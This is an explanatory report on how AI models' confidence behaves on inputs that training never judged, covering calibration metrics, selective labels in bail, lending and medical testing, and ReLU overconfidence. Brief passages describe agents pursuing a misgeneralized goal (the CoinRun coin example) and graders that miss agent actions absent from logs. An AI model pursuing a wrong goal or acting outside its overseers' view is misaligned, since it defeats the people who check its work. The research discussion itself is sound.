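# Confidence on unjudged inputs: how AI models behave where their training gave no feedback

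## Judged and unjudged inputs, and what a model's confidence means

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behavior from examples and feedback, not from rules a programmer wrote. The feedback can be the correct label for a photograph, a score in a game, or a person's judgment that one answer is better than another. This feedback covers only some of the inputs the model will receive. For example, a bank can only find out whether people repay if it lends to them, and the raters who compare a chatbot's answers see a small fraction of what users will later ask. An input is *judged* if training supplied a label, a reward or a comparison for it, and *unjudged* otherwise.

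A trained model produces outputs for both judged and unjudged inputs, often with the same confidence. A classifier trained only on adult faces will still classify a child's face, perhaps with 99% confidence. The answer may also be correct, since much of what a model learns from judged inputs carries over to unjudged ones. Applying it to those inputs is called *extrapolation*, and good and bad extrapolation can look the same from the outside. Statisticians have long studied a version of this problem, called missing data. It also arises in bail decisions, medical imaging, language models and AI agents.

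### How feedback enters training

In supervised learning, every training input comes with a label, and training adjusts the model to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, each action receives a score called a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. A reward carries less information than a label because it scores only the action the model took, without showing how any other action would have done. The rule a model learns for choosing outputs or actions is its *policy*.

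Language models first learn to imitate a large body of text, and most of the feedback from people comes afterwards, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits RLHF into two parts. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same query and pick the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to score answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to give answers with high scores. Picks are usually related to scores by the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF in a wider family of preference methods, some of which skip the reward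 model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a rater. The program compares the model's final answer with a reference and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Such checks are well suited to mathematics and programming. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) describes RLVR as the standard training for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A wrong guess and "I don't know" both earn 0, so the model loses no reward by guessing.

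### Four gaps in the feedback

Feedback runs out partly because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. This leaves four kinds of gaps.

Some inputs never enter the training sample. Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, trained a classifier to recognize gender from photographs of people aged 18 to 59 and then showed it younger and older faces. Among predictions made with 99% confidence, errors were 12 times as likely on the unfamiliar ages as on the familiar ones. They explain that training minimizes the loss over the inputs that occur, so it does not constrain the output for an input that has zero probability of occurring.

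In other data, every input is recorded but an earlier decision has hidden some of the outcomes. A bank keeps a refused applicant's form but never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, a pattern that researchers call selective labels. Medicine has the same difficulty. Manski (2026) points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that doctors can observe a patient's outcome only under the treatment the patient received. Collecting more records of the same kind does not supply the missing outcomes.

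In preference training, the gap is in the outputs. A rater may have seen the same query that a user later types, but with only two of the countless answers the language model could have written. The reward model also scores the answers no rater saw, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward whatever scores well. Developers can narrow the gap by collecting new comparisons as the language model changes, instead of relying on a fixed set from before training, though raters still see only a sample.

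Finally, the judge may not see everything the model did. This happens in a mild form in RLVR, where the reward depends only on the final answer, so a faulty argument that happens to end in the right number gets the full reward. The problem is more serious with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. If the grader reads a log that omits some of the agent's actions, the task counts as judged even though the grader never judged those actions.

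Wider sampling is an obvious remedy for missing age groups. It does little for refused loans, because someone would have to lend the money to learn the outcome, and nothing for actions missing from the logs.

### Three forms of confidence

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three things a model produces that "confidence" can refer to.

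The most basic measure of a model's confidence is a probability. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens in the answer. The model can also state a figure when a user asks for one, as in "I am 80% sure". Or it can show how confident it is by answering, hedging, or abstaining (declining to give a definite answer). Ordinary users see only the text, so they must rely on the stated figure and the choice to answer.

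These forms can disagree within one model. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a scoring rule in which a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining earned 0. At confidence c, the expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)λ, which is positive only when c exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% at a penalty of 1, about 91% at 10, and about 99% at 100. As the penalty rose, the models kept answering nearly every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, but its choices agreed with the threshold only 26% of the time. When the researchers applied the threshold for the model, its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

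Wang and colleagues concede that the stated figure may have poorly reflected the model's internal probability, and that the choice to answer may have matched that probability better. Even so, we can't draw conclusions about one form of confidence from a test of another.

Grading habits probably contribute. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. In the terms of the bet, λ and the threshold are both 0. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts and will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

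### Measuring whether confidence is deserved

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

The common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

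ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose model A answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right (80%), and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 22 are right (55%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in both groups, but the ECE does not show whether the gaps come from overconfidence or underconfidence.

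Model B also gets 70 of the 100 right, but it attaches 70% confidence to every answer. All its answers fall in a single bin where confidence matches accuracy, so its ECE is 0, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always has this effect. Two further measures help detect the problem.

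The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model gets the lowest score on average by giving the true probability that its answer is right. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

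| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (90% or 60%) | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.64 |
| Model B (always 70%) | 0.00 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

Model B scores better on ECE and worse on the other two measures. AUROC is also incomplete, because it depends only on the ranking. Subtracting 20 points from every one of model A's figures would leave its AUROC at 0.64. ECE changes with the choice of bins. Readers should be a little wary of a report that gives only one of these numbers, but at present reports more often give none. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

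All three measures require knowing whether each answer was right, so we can measure calibration on inputs that went unjudged in training only if someone judges them afterwards. That is easy for a photograph of a child but may be impossible for the refused loan.

### What judged inputs cannot settle

Two rules can agree on every judged input and disagree on all the others. So very good performance and calibration on judged inputs are not enough by themselves to justify trusting a model on unjudged ones.

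The video game CoinRun gives a simple example. An agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "run to the far right" earned the same reward. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) recounts that when the coin was placed elsewhere in tests, the agent ignored it completely, though it could still get through the levels skillfully. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that this combination may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can make more progress toward the wrong goal. Rewarding a plant-watering robot in only half of a room leaves its goal ambiguous in the same way.

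This ambiguity can arise without a neural network. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the early counts equally well. But by the model's equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%. The fitting procedure may return either pair, depending on where it starts.

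Models whose calibration matches on familiar inputs can also differ in calibration on unfamiliar ones. The same researchers trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting point of the final training stage, and compared the calibration curves of two of them. The curves were nearly identical on images from the four types of camera in the training data but markedly different on images from a fifth type, so no check on the first four would have shown which copy to prefer.

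How much, then, do judged inputs establish by themselves? Manski's work on missing data gives an exact answer. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

P(right) = P(right | judged) × P(judged) + P(right | unjudged) × P(unjudged)

Suppose 60% of inputs are judged and the model is right on 90% of those. The first product is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The second is between 0 and 0.4, because 40% of inputs are unjudged and the model's accuracy on them could be anything from 0 to 1. Overall accuracy is therefore between 54% and 94%. Economists call this a worst-case bound because, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains, it rests on no assumptions and so gives the widest range consistent with the data.

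The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the inputs are unjudged. Ten times as much data with the same share unjudged would give a more precise estimate of the 90%, but the range would still be 40 points wide. Calibration is uncertain for the same reason. If the model gives 90% confidence to every answer, its ECE is 0 on judged inputs but could be as high as 0.36 over all inputs and 0.90 on the unjudged inputs alone.

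Only assumptions can narrow the range, and stronger assumptions narrow it further but make the conclusion less credible. If the questions are yes-or-no and the model does at least as well as a coin flip on the unjudged ones, the lower end rises from 54% to 74%. Assuming that the unjudged inputs are just like the judged ones reduces the range to a single figure, 90%. That assumption is safe when the judged inputs were chosen at random, as in a well-run randomized trial, but Manski considers it rarely credible otherwise.

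### When confidence is warranted

This does not mean that models usually go wrong on unjudged inputs. The bound runs from 54% to 94%, and experiments have found both good and bad outcomes, sometimes from the same training recipe. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. Every question in the training data fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a shortcut, which in effect moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give different questions for "The dog that can bark will sleep", where the correct question begins with "will" and the shortcut's begins with "can". The researchers repeated the training 80 times with different random starting points. In one setting, most of the larger models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on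 such sentences, while some scored 0%. Changing the mix of other sentences in the training data changed how often models learned each rule, but even the most favorable mix did not eliminate the shortcut.

More varied training can help more decisively. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that collects apples while monsters chase it. When trained on 25-step episodes, the agent learned to value shields, which are useful while monsters are around, and it misbehaved in longer episodes once the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem and performed almost exactly as well as one trained on the full 200 steps. This is partly extrapolation and partly coverage, because the longer training episodes included stretches without monsters. Improvements in calibration can also generalize. Damani and colleagues added a Brier-score term to the RLVR reward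 and found better-calibrated confidence figures on datasets outside the training set.

Deciding whether a model's confidence on an unjudged input is warranted requires information beyond its score on judged inputs. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this problem in 1955 using colors. Past observations of green things fit "they will stay green" and "they will turn blue" equally well. A scientist who knows that color depends on the light an object reflects, and that physical properties tend to be stable, has a reason to prefer the first prediction. For a model, the reason for confidence might be that the judged inputs were chosen at random, or that training covered the feature that makes the new inputs different. Without such a reason, a calibrated model would report lower confidence or abstain, but ordinary training often does nothing to teach this.

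## Bail, loans and medical tests: outcomes known only for the cases let through

When police arrest someone in the United States, a judge decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on what the judge predicts the defendant would do if released, such as fail to appear in court. A model trained on past cases could help with this prediction, but a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge released that person. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Jailed defendants are unjudged inputs in this report's sense because, although a judge ruled on their cases, the model has no outcome to learn from.

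Suppose 100 defendants have the same criminal record and face the same charge. The judge releases 70 who seem calm in court and jails 30 who seem agitated. Seven of the 70 released defendants fail to appear (10%). Twelve of the 30 jailed defendants would have failed to appear (40%), although nobody finds this out. The true risk for a defendant with this record and charge is therefore 19%.

The court's data include each defendant's record and charge but not their manner, so a model trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% chance of failing to appear for all 100. An analyst who tests the model on other released defendants will find that 10% of them fail to appear and conclude that the model is calibrated, even though its prediction is 30 points too low for the jailed defendants.

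The 10% correctly measures how often people with this record fail to appear *when a judge has chosen to release them*. It would do no harm if the court used the model only on people a judge had already decided to release. But if the court uses the model to decide whom to release, the judge's screening, which kept the rate at 10%, is gone.

### Hidden information and missing groups

In this example the judge had information that the model lacked. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme hypothetical case, in which judges never release young defendants with a certain gang tattoo, the tattoo strongly predicts crime, and the data do not mention tattoos. A model trained on released defendants would then assign all young defendants the risk of those without the tattoo.

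A model can also go wrong when the data contain everything the judge saw. In New Hampshire, defendants may be ineligible for release if police arrested them for murder or for allegedly violating a domestic violence protective order. The data include the charge, but if judges release nobody with that charge, the model has no outcomes to learn from. It will still estimate these defendants' risk by extrapolating from people with other charges.

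The usual correction for an unrepresentative sample is *reweighting*. It counts each released defendant 1/p times, where p is the share of similar defendants whom judges release. Suppose judges release 80 of 100 defendants with short records, of whom 8 fail to appear, and 20 of 100 with long records, of whom 6 fail. The failure rate among the released is 14%. Reweighting counts each short-record defendant 1.25 times and each long-record defendant 5 times:

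(8 × 1.25 + 6 × 5) / 200 = 40 / 200 = 20%

This is the right answer for all 200 defendants as long as judges' choices within each group are unrelated to the risk of failing to appear. Hidden information breaks that condition. The calm and agitated defendants all have the same record, so each of the 70 released gets the same weight, 1/0.7, and the estimate stays at 10%.

Reweighting also fails when some groups are never released, because it requires every kind of defendant to have some chance of release, a condition known as *overlap* or positivity. If p is 0, the weight 1/p is undefined, and the data contain nobody to apply it to. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, because the people judges find easiest to refuse never appear among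 the released.

The researchers propose using the experts' own decisions to fill in the missing outcomes. Where experts almost always refuse, the researchers assume the experts are right and record the bad outcome they predicted as if it had happened. They tried this on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The model predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home within two years. The researchers knew the outcome only for investigated calls, so here the missing outcomes belonged to calls that workers thought harmless.

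On the real calls, a model trained only on investigated cases predicted fairly low risk for the calls that workers confidently dismissed. This extrapolation seems correct, but there are no outcomes to confirm it. The researchers then altered the data so that workers investigated only the kinds of calls they had almost always investigated, and every dismissed call was harmless. A model trained on the investigated cases in this data did not generalize to the dismissed calls, and testing it only on investigated calls did not reveal the failure. Adding the workers' decisions to the training data fixed the problem, as expected, since the altered data made every dismissal correct. If experts share a mistaken belief, the same method teaches it to the model.

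### Contraction: borrowing the most lenient judge's cases

Judges differ in how many people they release. *Contraction*, the method that Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed, uses those differences to compare a model with human judges without guessing at any missing outcome. It works as follows:

1. Find judges with similar caseloads. In New York City, the judge who hears a case is largely whoever is working in the courtroom at the time, so the assignment is close to random.
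2. Take the cases of the most lenient judge. Say this judge saw 100 defendants and released 90, so that the court knows 90 outcomes.
3. Rank those 90 by the model's predicted risk and, on paper, jail the riskiest until 80 remain, which is the number that a stricter judge released out of a similar 100.
4. Count the failures to appear among the remaining 80, and compare the total with the stricter judge's.

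The court observed every outcome in the count, because the model only jails people whom the lenient judge released, and a person in jail cannot fail to appear.

Kleinberg and colleagues applied this approach to data on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on released defendants and sorted the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear in court. Jailing the same number of extra people in order of predicted risk would have cut failures by 20.1%. Using the model's ranking, judges could have achieved the same 9.9% cut by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more. The stricter judges could have chosen everyone they additionally jailed from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

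These results are good evidence that the model ranks defendants better than the judges do, at least among people whom lenient judges release. They don't show what would happen to the 17.1% whom even the most lenient judges jailed. So contraction cannot evaluate a rule that releases more people than the most lenient judge, or different people. It also needs enough cases from that judge. And because it compares total failures, it does not show whether a predicted 10% risk is accurate for anyone in jail.

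The lenient judges may also have been better at reading people, in which case they would deserve some of the credit for the result. To check, the researchers trained a model only on defendants released by lenient judges and used it to predict outcomes for those released by stricter judges. If lenient judges had been unusually good at using hidden information, the predicted failure rates would have been too low, but they closely matched the actual rates. This is reassuring, though the test would miss a sign that all judges use in the same way. If no judge ever releases a defendant with the tattoo, the defendants released by lenient and strict judges will not differ in that respect.

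The same study also simulated a policy in which the model decides every case and so releases some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had no outcomes for those people, so they used those of released defendants with similar data. On that assumption, the model would have cut failures to appear by about 25% with no more people in jail. They then assumed instead that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. The reduction was still 58% as large, because most of it came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released. The model's decisions can therefore be sound even when its risk estimates for jailed defendants are in doubt.

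### Several decision-makers, and what remains uncertain

A second judge also helps with the original example. Suppose this judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases all 70 calm ones and 20 of the 30 agitated ones. If 7 of the calm defendants and 8 of the agitated ones fail to appear, the failure rate is 15 out of 90, or 16.7%, compared with 10% for the first judge. Since the two judges have similar caseloads and identical records, the difference is a sign that something outside the records matters.

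The worst-case bound is tighter for the lenient judge, who leaves fewer outcomes unknown. The stricter judge's 100 cases include 7 known failures and 30 unknown outcomes, so the true failure rate is between 7% and 37%. The lenient judge's 100 cases include 15 known failures and 10 unknown outcomes, so the rate is between 15% and 25%.

Can one do better and get an exact figure? Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and replace it with a formal analysis. They treat the assignment of judges as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that changes who gets released but has no other connection to the outcome. With two judges, their formula divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases:

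(15 − 7) / (90 − 70) = 8 / 20 = 40%

But the true rate is 19%. The formula is exact if the gap between the two judges' release rates is unrelated to hidden traits that predict failure, for example if the lenient judge released 10 percentage points more of both the calm and the agitated defendants. In the example, the judges differ only over the agitated defendants, so the formula gives that group's rate, 40%. Chen and colleagues think the condition is too strong in practice, and they derive bounds for when it fails.

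It can be worth using decision-makers other than the most lenient one. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) uses the running example of a lender whose loan officers decide applications while an AI system makes its own recommendations. If the system would refuse a loan that an officer approved, the repayment data show which was right. But there are no repayment data for applicants whom an officer refused and the system would approve, so the uncertainty grows with their share of the total.

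Suppose a system would approve everyone in a certain group, and two loan officers each see 100 similar applicants from it. A cautious officer approves 60, of whom 58 repay and 2 default. A permissive officer approves 65, of whom 50 repay and 15 default. Based on the permissive officer's records alone, the group's default rate could be anywhere from 15% to 50%. But 58 of the cautious officer's 100 applicants repaid, so the rate cannot exceed 42%. D'Amour explains that pooling decision-makers' records in this way, a method Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out in full, gives tighter bounds than the older practice of using only the most lenient decision-maker.

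Any range that remains can be so wide that either of two models could be the more accurate. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) describes a population in which only a quarter of the outcomes are known, split evenly between the two possible results. If these were loans, a model that predicts repayment for everyone and one that predicts default for everyone would each be wrong on half of the known cases. If all the refused applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong on 12.5% of the whole population and the second on 87.5%. If all would have defaulted, the figures swap, but the lender's records are the same in either case.

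Mansouri narrows the range by assuming that the odds of an outcome differ by at most a factor of Γ between hidden and observed cases that look the same in the data. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the bail example, the odds of failing to appear are 1/9 for released defendants and 2/3 for jailed ones, six times as high. An analyst who sets Γ at 2 would put the overall failure rate between 8.6% and 12.5%, which excludes the true rate of 19%. With Γ at 6, the range is 7.5% to 19%, which just includes it. The analyst cannot determine the right Γ from the records, so they have to justify their choice from knowledge of how judges decide.

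The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach appropriate levels of accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that a developer who measures accuracy only on observed outcomes may overstate it, so the documents the Act requires could leave out the people who matter most. They also show that some models can be compared despite the missing outcomes. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, when the observed data rule out an existing model as one of the best available, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

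### A lender that approved loans at random

Few institutions learn how wrong their usual evaluation was, because they would have to let through cases they normally refuse. Monedo, a financial technology company, did this with a small share of its loans in Spain, approving 1,967 applications at random. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) compared these loans with 39,579 approved in the usual way. They called a loan bad if the customer fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Of the ordinary loans, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of the randomly approved ones.

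The researchers then trained a scoring model on ordinary loans, estimated its performance in several ways, and checked each estimate against the random sample. The usual evaluation, on other ordinary loans, missed the true AUROC by 0.123 (the root-mean-square error over repeated trials), which is large given that chance already scores 0.5. Reweighting was no better, with an error of 0.128. It gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones, so it can't account for the kinds of applicants the company never accepted.

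The researchers' own method had an error of only 0.011. It gives each refused applicant a default probability from a scoring model the lender used earlier, then uses that probability to draw a random outcome. It evaluates the new model on accepted and refused applicants together and averages the results over many draws. The method requires a reasonable guess about the refused applicants, but in simulations even a poor guess was better than leaving them out.

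Those simulations also show that missing groups can cause large errors even when nothing is hidden from the scoring model. Evaluating the model on accepted artificial applicants suggested that about 1.4% of the loans it would approve were bad, but the actual figure was about 21%.

Testing models only on accepted applicants can misrank them as well as misstate their performance. In an earlier study by an overlapping team, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues trained versions of a model with different settings and ranked them by AUROC, once on accepted applicants and once on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so choosing the top model on accepted applicants was about as useful as choosing one at random.

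Lenders have long tried to repair the training data as well, by assigning outcomes to the people they refused. The practice is called *reject inference*. The 2024 study compared several versions on the random sample:

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 0.182 |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 0.235 |
| Label them by the model's own predictions (hard cutoff) | 0.803 | 0.183 |
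| Label them at random, at the default rate assumed for their score range (parceling) | 0.804 | 0.180 |
| Leave them out but reweight accepted applicants | 0.804 | 0.184 |
| Label a selected part of them (bias-aware self-learning) | 0.817 | 0.176 |

Most of the gains are tiny. When a lender labels refused applicants with the model's own predictions, the model's confidence on unjudged inputs becomes its training data, and any wrong predictions are treated as real outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues designed their method, in the last row, to limit this. It skips the refused applicants who least resemble accepted ones, and it assigns labels with a simpler model whose probabilities are better calibrated. They still conclude that reject inference has modest potential and that lenders would gain more from better evaluation.

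### Untested patients

A doctor who doesn't test a patient for a disease usually doesn't learn whether the patient had it. Doctors tend to test people who look ill or are in pain, and a patient's appearance may not be recorded in the data. A model trained only on tested patients is therefore likely to overstate the risk for untested ones. This bias is the opposite of the one in the bail example, where judges released the people who seemed safest.

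If hospital data count untested patients as negative, every patient has a label, so an analyst can't count the missing outcomes as they could with bail. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) is about a form of this problem called *disparate censorship*, in which doctors test some groups of patients more than others. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients in each of two groups have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors test 80 of the sick patients in one group and 40 in the other, and the tests are always right. The recorded rates are then 8% in the first group and 4% in the second, although the true rate is 10% in both. A model trained on these data will learn that the second group has half the risk of the first, and testing it against the same data won't reveal the error.

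The remedy in that work is to estimate untested patients' outcomes during training rather than treat those patients as negative. On artificial data, this reduced the performance gap between groups without making the model worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Results on real sepsis data were similar.

Some missing medical outcomes are also easier to recover than those of jailed defendants. If a patient leaves and gets treatment at another hospital, that hospital may have a record of the outcome. Because tracing outcomes takes effort, Mansouri gives priority to cases in which the outcome is most uncertain and would most change the estimate of the model's worst errors, relative to the effort of finding out. In experiments with loans whose known outcomes were deliberately hidden, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty,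 compared with 16% when the same number were recovered at random.

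## Image classifiers on pictures unlike any in their training

An image classifier can receive pictures that are nothing like its training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a network that learned only to read handwritten digits. The network still has to divide 100% among the ten digits, and ideally each would get about 10%. In 2018, researchers proved that a common type of network gives almost 100% to one answer when an input is far enough from its training data. Five years later, another group found that networks usually drift toward a cautious guess as pictures become less like the training data. Both results are correct, but they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input.

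### Why confidence can grow with distance

A classifier computes a score for each class, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With two classes, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is now the first class's score minus the second's. A difference of 0 gives the first class a probability of 50%, and a difference of 6 gives it 99.8%.

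Many networks compute these scores with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) examines what happens when an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, which for a picture means making every pixel brighter. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the class scores are linear. The multiplied input moves along a straight ray, which can't return to a convex region after leaving it, so the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, each score changes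 at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one class's score pulls ahead of the others without limit and its probability approaches 1. The theorem covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in any region.

Suppose that in the last region the score for "cat" is 0.5α + 0.3 and the score for "dog" is 0.2α + 0.2:

| α | Cat score | Dog score | Cat's lead | Confidence in "cat" |
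|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 95.7% |
| 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 99.8% |
| 40 | 20.3 | 8.2 | 12.1 | 99.999% |

The confidence rises only because the two lines have different slopes, so no training picture needs to be anywhere near the last few rows. The answer may still be right, since a very bright picture of a cat shows a cat, but confidence also rises if the starting picture is random noise. Hein and colleagues tried this with networks trained on several standard image collections. The median multiplier that brought noise to 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles), and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers.

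Extrapolating in a straight line is sometimes correct. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, point out that a ReLU network trained on the function |x| near zero can extrapolate it with almost no error, because |x| consists of two straight lines. The same kind of network fails on x², which keeps curving upward.

### Temperature scaling, rejection and a different design

The usual fix for an overconfident classifier is *temperature scaling*, which divides every score by a fixed number T. Developers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar pictures held back from training. With T = 10, the confidence at α = 20 in the example falls from 99.8% to 65%, but at α = 200 it is back at 99.8%. A reject option, which makes the classifier abstain when its confidence is below some threshold, also fails, because far enough along the ray the confidence exceeds any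 threshold below 100%.

Temperature scaling can still help with less extreme inputs. Li and Hoiem tested classifiers on unfamiliar dog breeds, animal species and ages, and found that temperature scaling reduced highly confident errors. Averaging ten temperature-scaled networks worked best overall.

An older design, the radial basis function network, does not have the problem. Each training example adds to the scores of nearby inputs by an amount that fades with distance. Suppose the cat score is 2e^(−r²), where r is the distance to the only cat example, and the dog score is 0. Confidence in "cat" is 88% at a distance of 0, 68% at 1, and 50% at 3. With K classes, all the scores fade to 0 as distance grows, and each class gets a probability of 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this, which shows that a lack of labels does not by itself force a classifier to be confident.

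### Training for low confidence on noise

When training doesn't constrain a classifier's output on strange pictures, one option is to add such pictures to the training data. Hein and colleagues generated noise images by scrambling the pixels of real pictures or choosing pixels at random, then blurring the result. In their first method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), noise images made up half of every training batch, and the loss penalized high confidence on them. The second, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), also searched for the slight alteration of each noise image that produced the highest confidence, and penalized the confidence on the altered image.

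These were the average confidences of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, for which a uniform guess is 10%:

| Pictures shown | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures of the same ten classes | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

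The network's error rate on familiar pictures was 8.87% with ordinary training, the same with CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET, so training it to be cautious on noise did not reduce accuracy here. Both methods give the network feedback on noise, rewarding low confidence. This also lowered its confidence on pictures of house numbers, but had no effect on photographs of other objects, which look much more like the training pictures. CEDA did not prevent high confidence even on slightly altered noise.

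The theorem still applies to networks trained with either method, because they consist of ReLU units. ACET raised the median multiplier needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 for a network trained on CIFAR-100.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixels have a maximum brightness, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. When they clipped their brightened noise back to valid pixel values, the ordinary networks still gave almost all of it more than 95% confidence. But the researchers had to construct those images. The ordinary digit network was already less confident on unfamiliar pictures that nobody had designed to fool it, averaging 65% on clothing and 46% on noise, compared with 99% on digits.

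### Drifting toward a constant guess

Other researchers had already reported this drop in confidence in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which found that classifiers for images, text and speech tend to give their top answer a lower probability on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones they get right. The probabilities were useful for ranking inputs but were poor estimates of the true chance of being right.

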